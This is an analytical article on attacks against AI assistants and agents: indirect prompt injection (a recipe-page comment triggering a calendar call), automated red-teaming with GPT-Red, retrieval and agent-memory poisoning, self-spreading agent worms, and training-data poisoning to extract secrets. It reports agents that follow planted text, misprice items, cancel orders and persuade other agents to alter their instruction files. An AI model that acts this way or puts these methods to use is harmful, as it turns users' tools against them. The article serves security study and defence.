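| 1 | Instructions for the assistant and descriptions of its tools | the application's designer |
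| 2 | A request to summarise the recipe page | the user |
| 3 | A call to the tool that fetches web pages | the model |
| 4 | The recipe | the website's owner |
| 4 | The comment about the calendar | **the attacker** |
| 5 | A call to the calendar tool with the words "buy lemons" | the model, **following the attacker** |
| 6 | Confirmation that the entry exists | the calendar program |
| 7 | A summary of the recipe | the model |

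The attack succeeds at step 5. The model has to continue a text that contains two requests, one from the user and one from the stranger. A calendar call would normally be a very unlikely response to a request for a summary, but the comment makes it more likely. If the model produces the call, the surrounding program receives a correctly formed request to use a tool that the user has connected, and runs it. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority to carry out the stranger's request.

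The attacker wrote one entry in the table and saw none of the others. They didn't need to know the calendar tool's name or how to format a call to it, because the model had the tool's description and turned plain English into the right command. An SQL injection, by contrast, usually has to fit the grammar of the command around it.

The comment in this example is in plain view, but an attacker can also use text that the model receives and a person is unlikely to notice. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that used text too faint for people to notice in a screenshot, or text that became visible only when software shrank an image. The user may also miss the result, because many people read only the final answer, and the summary at step 7 need not mention the calendar.

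Kai Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of such attacks in 2023. Until then, researchers had mostly worried about users who typed hostile prompts themselves. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party could deliver hostile prompts through a web page, and they demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they had built. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits Greshake with coining the term "indirect prompt injection".

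### Ranking instructions by source

Developers try to prevent step 5 by training models to rank instructions by source. In OpenAI's scheme, instructions from the system and the application's developer outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that arrives through a tool. The recipe comment arrives in a tool result, so the assistant should treat it as part of the page, not as a request.

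To teach this, the developer puts a model in situations where instructions conflict and rewards it for obeying the higher-ranked one. In the recipe case, the model would earn the reward only if it summarised the page without adding the reminder to the calendar. Refusing to read the page would earn nothing. Over many such cases, training changes the weights so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

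The ranking exists only in those changed probabilities. The model has no separate mechanism to enforce it at step 5, just as it has no equivalent of a parameterised query. The comment is an input to the calculation that determines whether the model follows it, so an attacker can look for wording that changes the result. The forged reasoning of Ye and colleagues succeeded this way.

OpenAI describes the training in similar terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company teaches the model to recognise and resist injection attempts, and hopes to develop "judgment that generalizes to new situations". (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

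The model needs judgement because a ban on obeying documents would make assistants much less useful. A user who asks an agent to install a program by following its online guide wants the agent to carry out the guide's steps. If one of those steps is to upload the user's passwords, the agent should stop. That step comes from the same source as the others, so the ranking alone doesn't separate them, and the model has to work out which steps serve the user's request.

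A model's learned defences can also weaken from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its November 2026 models and adjusted them in response. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get forbidden help from a model. It differs from indirect injection, but defending against either depends partly on training.

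### Training an attacker to train the defender

Training a model to resist these attacks requires a large supply of examples, which people are slow to write. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model built to produce them automatically.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks several defender models and all of them learn at the same time. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. It earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, while a defender earns one for resisting the attack and still finishing its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of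 its largest post-training runs.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by running it on a copy of the competition organised by Dziemian and colleagues, with an older model, GPT-5.1, as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and human attackers in 13 per cent. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it had not simply memorised attacks that worked in them.

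GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. It then sent its attack to the real machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker with only a comment form would not have had the simulation, but might be able to build one if the product used a publicly available model.

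OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every main model since GPT-5.3, and used the finished version to train GPT-5.6. One of the early versions discovered a kind of attack that imitates a model's private reasoning, much like the forgeries of Ye and colleagues. These attacks worked more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its generation. OpenAI also checked that the new model had not become safer merely by refusing more requests, and found no loss of ordinary ability.

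The company keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it. Others can still use the method, since the attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained also learned from whether its attempts succeeded.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports direct and indirect attacks separately. GPT-Red controlled one message in each test, and OpenAI counted each run of the defending model as one attempt.

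TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that, by this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, a rate about 75 times as high. One likely reason is that the agent has to read outside content closely and use it, whereas a user's attempt to overrule the developer is easier to recognise as a conflict.

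The two smaller models in the family did slightly better than Sol on indirect attacks, with failure rates of 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. The differences may be too small to mean much. A weaker model may also be unable to carry out some injected instructions that a stronger one could complete.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks in the GPT-Red test, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate was about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a lower resistance rate for the related GPT-6 Sol, so the large improvement did not extend to the whole family.

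OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's own competitions. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Anthropic had published separate injection results for four types of agent and shown how attack success rates changed with repeated attempts. The table compares some of these figures.

| Model | Test | How success was counted | Attack success rate |
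|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | at least once in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | agent operating a screen, no added safeguards | first attempt | 17.8% |
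| Claude Opus 4.6 | agent operating a screen, no added safeguards | at least once in 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra used different attackers, tasks and ways of counting, so the table does not show that Claude was 85 times as vulnerable. Claude's agent was operating a screen, where hostile text can appear anywhere in an image, and had none of the extra protections that a finished product might have, whereas Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, including Mythos 5.1, which resists indirect injection better.

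Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes training as one of several protections, alongside monitoring after release and safeguards that operate while the model is running. This makes scores harder to interpret, because a user can't infer from a score for the model alone how often an attack on the whole product would work, or from a score for the product how much of the protection comes from the model.

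Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that some studies count a single click on hostile content, while others require the agent to finish what the attacker wanted. If an agent clicks on a false sign-in notice and then leaves the page, the attack has succeeded only by the first standard.

Even for one model, the failure rate depends heavily on the situation. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task had access to a simulated message board, where planted messages urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the messages 52 per cent of the time, whereas it failed 3.77 per cent of the time in the GPT-Red test. GPT-6 Astra never followed the messages. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52 per cent is no better an estimate of everyday risk than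 3.77 per cent. TechRepublic notes that the GPT-Red percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

### Many attempts

A low failure rate may be poor protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For GPT-5.6 Sol's indirect rate and 20 attempts, this gives

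1 − (1 − 0.0377)^20 ≈ 54 per cent

The same calculation for the newer models shows how much a lower single-attempt rate helps.

| Model and single-attempt rate | 20 independent attempts | 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% | 54% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol, 2.87% | 44% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% | 4% | 19% |

An attacker would need about 18 independent attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 330 against GPT-6 Astra. Attempts take very little effort when a program can post comments or send emails automatically.

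Real attempts are not independent, however. The agent backdoor's successes, for example, were clustered. In the extreme case, an attack might always succeed on 3.77 per cent of tasks and always fail on the rest, so 20 attempts at the same randomly chosen task would be no more likely to succeed than one. The success rate for 20 attempts with a fixed set of attacks should therefore lie between 3.77 per cent and the 54 per cent expected if attempts were independent.

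The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how large this effect can be. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have raised the success rate to 79 per cent, and 200 would have made success practically certain. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, so on some tasks all 200 attempts failed.

An attacker who learns from failures, as GPT-Red does, can do better than the formula predicts, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. A write-without-read attacker who gets no response can only vary the text and hope that the variations fail for different reasons.

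Attacks are also dependent when many readers encounter the same planted comment. If 20 people ask the same assistant to summarise the recipe, the hostile text is identical each time and the contexts are similar, so it may fail for all 20 or work for most of them. The average number of victims is the same as with independent attempts, but extreme outcomes are more likely. This matters to a company because a single page could cause hundreds of incidents.

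The formula predicts that, at the GPT-Red rates, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 44 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 per cent of the time against its GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan's figures were 27.0 and 8.5 per cent. Differences between tasks could explain why Sol's figure is lower than predicted, but not why Astra's is higher, because they can only reduce the benefit of repetition. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have worked better per attempt against Astra than GPT-Red's did.

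Astra's failure rate was an eighteenth of Sol's in the GPT-Red test but about a third of Sol's in Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's selection of attacks may explain some of the difference, since it perhaps chose especially strong ones. But OpenAI had also continued to train Astra with the GPT-Red method, and a model is likely to resist the kind of attack it has trained against better than other attacks. Although the two ratios use different counts, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the internal test overstates the improvement.

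### Why a fixed test overstates safety

Many tests of injection use a fixed collection of attacks. Let s(a) be the success rate of an attack a against a particular system, and A the collection. The test then measures

the average of s(a) over all the attacks in A

But an attacker who can study the system will look for the attack with the highest s(a), whether or not it is in A, rather than choose one from A at random. The developer can bring the average over A close to zero by training against A, or by blocking the phrases it contains, and still leave other attacks as effective as before.

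One of OpenAI's older tests placed known attacks in the output of "connectors", which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9 per cent of the attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. Yet GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, so the perfect score showed only that GPT-5.5 could resist the known attacks. OpenAI has since dropped this test and a harder one covering search and other tools, because recent models score too well for the results to be informative.

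In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, tailoring each attack to the defence's design. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90 per cent for most, although the developers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero. The defences had worked against the attacks their developers tried, but a real attacker can choose an attack after the defence is in place. Zhang and colleagues cite another group that defeated all eight of the indirect-injection defences it examined.

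Zhang and colleagues then ran a similar test on agents that browse the web. They built mock versions of ten real websites and added pop-ups that looked and read like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to a page or download that the attacker controlled, whose address didn't appear on the screen. The defences included detectors for hostile content, checks on each proposed action, and warnings in the agent's prompt.

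An attacking program had details of how each defence worked and could use the defended agent's responses to revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm. Success rates averaged 91.87 per cent over ten defence set-ups for agents that received only an image of the screen, and 91.99 per cent over 11 set-ups for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The pop-ups contained no obviously malicious instruction, so defences that searched for one had little to detect.

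*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continually tests its Gemini models with attacks that adapt to their defences. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

The success rates in the browsing study, like those in the public competition, overstate what a blind attacker could achieve, because the attacking program also knew the website and the user's task. But Zhang and colleagues found that pop-ups refined against one agent worked unchanged on others.

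## What happens when the hostile text is stored and retrieved later?

The comment about lemons can affect an assistant only while the recipe page is in its context. But if a program copies the comment into a document store, or the assistant saves it to its own memory, the text can come back in later sessions even if nobody opens the page again.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* gives a harmless example. An application answers questions about people's favourite books using a file that users can add to through a web form. One user enters the claim that everyone's favourite is *The Divine Comedy* and that all other information is out of date. When someone later asks what Sonia Young likes to read, the search program fetches this claim along with the true entry, and the model gives the attacker's answer.

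The attacker writes once, but the text has to pass three stages before it changes an answer or an action:

P(influence) = P(stored) × P(fetched, once stored) × P(followed, once fetched)

The hostile text has to be stored only once, and can then be retrieved and followed in any later session. If the system has a 10 per cent chance of retrieving and following the text on each of 1,000 later questions, the text changes about 100 answers. Retrieval depends on the system's design. As *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) explains, a program may load some stored text into every session by default and search for the rest only when it seems relevant.

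### Fetching the text and believing it

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied the last two stages in document stores. The attacker can add texts to a store but can't read it or query the model. The attacker picks a question, such as who heads OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook.

The search program, or retriever, turns the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then gives the model the texts that best match the question, five in these tests. A planted text therefore has to meet two conditions. It has to match the question well enough to be among those five (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the false answer when the text is in its context (the generation condition).

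The two conditions can conflict, because the best match for a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to state the falsehood. An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question as the first part. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can adjust that part's wording to improve the match.

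In each collection, the researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions and counted a success when the false answer appeared in the reply. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 model.

| Collection | Genuine texts | Success without access to the retriever | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 90% |

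Keeping the retriever secret gave no protection here. The size of the collection hardly mattered, because a planted text needs to rank above only the few genuine texts that match the same question. In tests on Natural Questions, the attack worked best with both parts of the text. The question alone was retrieved every time but produced the false answer in only 3 per cent of cases. When only the false passages were planted, about half of them reached the model and the success rate was 69 per cent.

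These figures overstate the attack's strength because the attacker planted five texts and the retriever fetched five, so the model often saw nothing else. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that such a test measures whether a model follows planted text, not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. The attacker also knew the exact question. Real systems usually split long documents into chunks, which can break up the planted text. *Confundo* (2026) notes that earlier tests often avoided this problem by using very short documents.

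### One document against newer models

A single planted document still works on much newer models, though less reliably. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) let the attacker plant one text of at most 100 words alongside four genuine texts. Against GPT-5.5, the single-text version of the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 30 to 46 per cent of questions, depending on the collection. An attack that presented the true answer as out of date succeeded on 69 to 91 per cent.

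The most effective wording has changed between models. A text written as a direct instruction succeeded on 91 to 99 per cent of questions against GPT-5.2, but on only 53 to 57 per cent against GPT-5.5. However, Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, which would include replies that mentioned it only to reject it.

Korn tested the out-of-date wording with one planted text per question, using GPT-5-mini in every system. The attack succeeded on 81.9 per cent of questions in a simple system that fetched ten texts and answered at once, but on only 24.4 per cent when the model used code to work through a much larger set of related texts. The rate for a system that could run further searches was between the two. All three systems were about 92 per cent accurate without an attack. The attack probably succeeds less often in systems that read more because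 the planted text competes with more genuine evidence.

### When the attacker doesn't know the question

A write-without-read attacker rarely knows exactly what someone will ask. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found a way to work around this when attacking agents that run many web searches and then write a report. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Differently worded questions on the same topic often led to the same Reddit threads and YouTube pages, where anyone can comment.

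The researchers posted nothing on the web. Instead, they intercepted the agents' searches and added about 13 words to the result for one frequently fetched page, recommending something they had invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. The agents fetched the page in 57 to 76 per cent of runs. When they did, their reports named the invention 38 to 51 per cent of the time. For the agent called STORM, this gives

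0.762 × 0.486 ≈ 37 per cent

of all reports. The other two agents named it in 31 and 22 per cent.

The method's success depends on the topic. Questions about cancelling a subscription repeatedly returned the same threads, but those about weight-loss supplements returned almost no repeated page that an attacker could edit. The researchers also chose each target from the agents' own search records, which an outsider wouldn't have. They ran the agents on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and did not attack commercial systems. User-written pages supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4 per cent in those of OpenAI's Deep Research, so the two products may differ greatly in how exposed they are.

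### Four ways into an agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory is a document store that the agent writes for itself. An outsider who wants to add an entry has to get the agent to write it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can't read the agent's memory, instructions or reasoning, doesn't know which model it uses, and can't pose as its user. The attacker can read public documentation and place text in the web pages, emails and files that the agent will process. The paper identifies four channels through which such text can reach memory.

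| Channel | What starts the write | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | text that tells the agent to remember something | A recipe page tells assistants to remember that the user loves lemons, and the agent saves this as the user's preference. |
| Standing memory policy | the agent's general instructions to save useful information | A page mentions that the local market closes at noon on Mondays. The agent judges this useful and saves it. |
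| Summarising a long session | the context fills up or the session ends | Three pages in a long session about dinner plans call lemons essential. The agent's summary keeps the repeated claim. |
| Turning experience into a skill | the agent finishes a task and decides that the steps are reusable | A recipe's instructions for making a shopping list include adding lemons. The agent saves the procedure and adds lemons to every later list. |

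With an explicit instruction, the attacker controls both whether the agent writes and what it writes. In the other three channels, the model decides what to keep, so the attacker has to make the text seem worth keeping. A skill can do more harm than a stored fact because the agent carries out its steps. Some agents also revise their skills after use, so if adding lemons causes no error, the agent may treat the step as proven and build later steps around it.

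### Results on OpenClaw and HERMES

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to test six kinds of attack on these channels. Its 3,240 attacks are set in everyday work such as email, web browsing and running code. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and HERMES can also write and refine its own skills.

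In the first session of each test, the agent does a task that involves the hostile text. Another model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the memory contains either. In a later session, the user makes a related request, and the checking model decides whether the agent's response reflects the planted instruction. The retrieval success rate is the share of responses that reflect it, counting only cases where the agent had saved the instruction.

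Across the two agents, the attack success rate averaged 50.46 per cent and the retrieval success rate averaged 41.05 per cent. For each kind of attack, multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that changed later behaviour, which the table shows as "both".

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | Effect if saved | Both | HERMES: saved | Effect if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
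| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until the agent summarises | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Extra step in a skill | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 5% | 67% | 65% | 43% |

The agents' results differ eightfold, which the overall averages don't show. HERMES saves information more freely, and its limit of 2,200 characters makes it summarise its memory sooner. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so planted text is always in its context. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The features that help HERMES learn from long work also make it easier to poison.

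Another model might behave differently. In the email, web and Slack tests, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool.

### False statements that contain no instruction

Dash and colleagues also tested four programs designed to detect prompt injection. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of the attacks that contained recognisable commands but only 43 per cent of those that didn't. The other three were also worse at catching attacks without such commands.

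These detectors look for signs such as "remember", "from now on" or an order addressed to the agent. The sentence "The market closes at noon on Mondays" has none of these signs and reads the same whether true or false. To recognise it as hostile, a detector would need the market's real hours or the identity of the writer, and the text contains neither. More training on examples can't add this information. When the researchers retrained a detector called PIGuard on memory attacks, it caught 47 per cent of the attacks without commands, up from 18 per cent. However, its false alarms rose from 0.3 to 5.3 per cent, and it caught slightly fewer of the obvious attacks.

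Current models have a similar weakness when they decide what to save. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six models as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions in November 2026, planting false details such as a supplier's bank account in documents they read. The five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saved something from 53 per cent of the documents that simply stated a false detail, but from only 12 per cent of those that contained blunt instructions. The sixth, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, saved something from every document.

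With no checks on the memory, the planted items later caused a wrong action in 2 per cent of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick. They worked best where the memory held nothing to contradict them. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 42 per cent succeeded when the user had already given a different detail, and 86 per cent when the user had given none. An attacker who can't read the memory has to guess where these gaps are.

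### How long a planted memory lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed single planted texts through long sequences of tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna received the hostile text once, in a tool result during its first session, and then continued with ordinary work. The researchers tested five memory systems and counted only what happened in later sessions.

In sequences of up to 35 tasks, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 15 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on the memory system. The range rose to 30 to 71 per cent when another model first refined the text by testing it on the same memory system in a separate environment. A blind attacker would have to guess which memory system the target used to refine the text this way.

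Attackers seldom had trouble getting hostile text into memory. The memory system Graphiti saved some form of the unrefined text in 98 per cent of runs, but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. Graphiti keeps full records of past sessions but searches short facts extracted from them, which can omit the hostile text.

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which helps the attacker. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, the planted text affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks in any system. In Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable, it affected none. An agent used for months may therefore be harder to poison than most tests suggest. But because each run included many tasks, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of runs on the system with the 5.3 per cent rate.

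An agent can also copy a planted memory by fetching it, acting on it, and saving a record of the session that contains the same instruction. With the refined texts, 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions that fetched hostile text fetched at least one such copy. Deleting only the original entry would leave the copies in place.

### Text that spreads from agent to agent

If an agent can send messages, it can also copy hostile text to other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an early demonstration, Morris II, which spread prompts between AI email assistants. *Prompt Infection* (2024) reported that self-copying prompts did better than other prompts in most of its tests on groups of cooperating agents.

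Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, ran a larger controlled study with OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. OpenClaw searches its memory only on demand, but at the start of every session it loads certain plain-text instruction files, which the agent can edit. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex have a similar arrangement. In the *AgentWorm* study, an infected agent tried to persuade another to add hostile text to one of these files. The text contained instructions to perform an extra task whenever the new agent restarted and to pass the text on.

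A trial succeeded only if the second agent saved the text, performed the task and passed the text on. Of 2,250 trials, 63 per cent succeeded, ranging from 40 per cent with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5. Each trial allowed three attempts, with up to eight messages per attempt. On the first attempt, the two models' rates were 22 and 62 per cent. The infected agent reads each reply and can answer objections, so the attack can use feedback that the original attacker never sees.

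The researchers also followed the text through chains of up to five further agents. When each agent had to write out the text again, the wording gradually weakened, for example from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion, and the chains averaged 3.0 steps. When the agents passed on a link or an installable package, the text stayed the same, and the chains averaged 4.1 steps for links and 4.8 for packages.

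Whether such text would spread widely depends on how many agents each infected one reaches:

new infections per infected agent = new agents reached × success rate

An outbreak grows while this number is above 1. The researchers assumed five new contacts in each round of interaction, which gives 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. They did not measure how many contacts real agents have. At Kimi-K2.5's success rate, an outbreak would die out if each infected agent reached fewer than 2.5 new agents before its owner removed the text.

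## Can an attacker who only writes end up reading secrets?

An attacker who can only write data can learn secrets if a program that can read them also processes the attacker's data, and the attacker can see some of the result. The program might be a model that was trained on private records and now answers the public's questions, or an assistant with a confidential file and a stranger's email in the same context. The attacker can't open the records or the file, but can choose data that makes the program reveal more about them.

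### When writing upward is safe

An auction site might keep bids secret but let bidders revise their own bids and tell them whether they are in the lead. If the highest rival bid is a whole number of pounds between 1 and 1,000,000, an attacker who bids £500,000 learns from the reply which half of the range contains it. The attacker can keep halving the range this way and find the exact figure in 20 bids, even though each bid only writes to the site's records. Without the replies, the attacker would learn nothing from bidding.

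In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property called non-interference, which rules out such leaks. A system has it if changing the secret data never changes what an outsider sees, as long as the outsider's own inputs stay the same. If D is the secret data, P is what the attacker writes and out(D, P) is everything the attacker can observe, then

out(D₁, P) = out(D₂, P) for every D₁, D₂ and P

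A letterbox passes this test because a person posting a letter sees the same thing whatever is already inside, but the auction site fails it. The Bell–LaPadula rules can let a stranger write to a higher level because they also forbid programs at that level from writing anything to a lower one.

A public chatbot trained on private data fails the non-interference test even when nobody attacks it, because its answers depend on that data. A login page also fails, because it has to reveal whether a password was right. Non-interference is too strict for most useful systems, so the practical question is how much they leak. An attacker who can write can choose P, and will look for one that makes the two outputs as different as possible.

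### Making someone else's record stand out

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to training. The attacker adds examples to a training set once and can then query the trained model. The main goal is membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from patients in a medical trial, membership could reveal a diagnosis.

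A model is usually more confident about examples it trained on, but the difference is often too small to reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Adding correctly labeled copies of that record doesn't help the attacker, because the model then becomes confident whether or not the original was there. Mislabeled copies work much better because they teach the model the wrong answer, so the original, if present, noticeably shifts the model back toward the right one.

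The trick works perfectly on a simple classifier that labels a picture by a majority vote of the three most similar training pictures. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a particular picture of a ship is in the data. They add one copy labelled "ship", one labelled "truck", and a slightly altered copy also labelled "truck". If the original is present, the three closest matches are the original and the two exact copies, so "ship" wins by two votes to one. If it is absent, the altered copy takes its place and "truck" wins. The attacker needs only one query to find out, provided no other training picture is as similar.

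The result is less clean for neural networks, but the effect is still large. Tramèr and colleagues trained image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled pictures. Without poisoning, the models' confidence in the correct label for one picture of a ship was at least 99.98 per cent, whether or not they had trained on it. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, confidence was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent for models that had trained on the original and at most 2.4 per cent for the others.

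With eight mislabelled copies per target, or about 0.03 per cent of the training set, the attack detected 59 per cent of the targets that were in the data, up from 7 per cent without poisoning. In both cases it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the targets that were not in the data. The experiment targeted 250 pictures at once, so each model trained on 2,000 poisoned copies in total, but results were similar with 50 targets. Poisoning made the most difference for unremarkable pictures. Among the 5 per cent that were hardest to detect without poisoning, four copies per target raised the detection rate from 0.1 to 43 per cent.

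This attacker can't see the training set but needs to know the target picture, or one that looks like it, and to see the model's confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried to recover a secret they had not seen, a random six-digit number in the training text of a small language model. They ranked all million possibilities by the probability the model assigned to each. Adding 64 poisoned passages to the training text moved the median secret from 9,018th on the list to 230th. These passages repeated the text that came before the secret but continued it with zeros, the equivalent of a wrong label.

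The second figure assumes that the attacker could also choose the text before the secret. An attacker who only knew that text gained 1.8 bits of information on average. Each bit halves the number of guesses, so the list became about 3.5 times shorter (2^1.8).

### Newer attacks on language models

Membership inference without poisoning remains weak against pretrained language models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested models with up to 1 billion parameters. In practical settings, a strong attack scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recent poisoning studies have had more success with fine-tuning.

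Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, removed two of the earlier attack's main requirements. Their attacker doesn't need to target a particular record or see anything beyond the text of the model's answers. The attacker knows what subject the developer is collecting examples about, such as mathematics, but not which model the developer will train. They contribute ordinary questions with answers and, for each question, add a second example in which the prompt requests a question on that topic and the response is the question itself. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including ones that other people contributed.

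An attacker who placed 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000 genuine ones could recover more of the other contributors' questions almost word for word. The share recovered rose from 2.38 to 8.84 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and from 1.90 to 5.85 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a different data set. The poisoned examples looked harmless, and even the best filter missed most of them.

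However, the attacker can't be sure which answers reproduce real training data. The attack generated roughly 40,000 answers, an average of 100 on each of about 400 topics. The main tests also trained the models to predict the questions as well as the answers, which directly encouraged memorisation of what contributors had asked.

An attacker can also target one person's secret. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) planted records in the same format as the target, such as a named person's Social Security number, but with random numbers. To each record they added a short prefix designed so that training on the record would make the model less likely to produce its wrong number after the normal wording. The model then had to memorise the real number as an exception. After training on the poisoned data, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave at least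 98 of 100 secrets a probability above one half. Without poisoning, they gave no secret a probability above one tenth.

This attacker has to know the record's format and the words before the secret, and needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the target to design the prefixes. The amount of poison also has to be right. In a small model, 100 planted records per secret worked best, 50 had little effect, and 500 or more weakened the attack. The models also trained on the data 20 times, which encourages memorisation and is far more repetition than most web text gets in pretraining.

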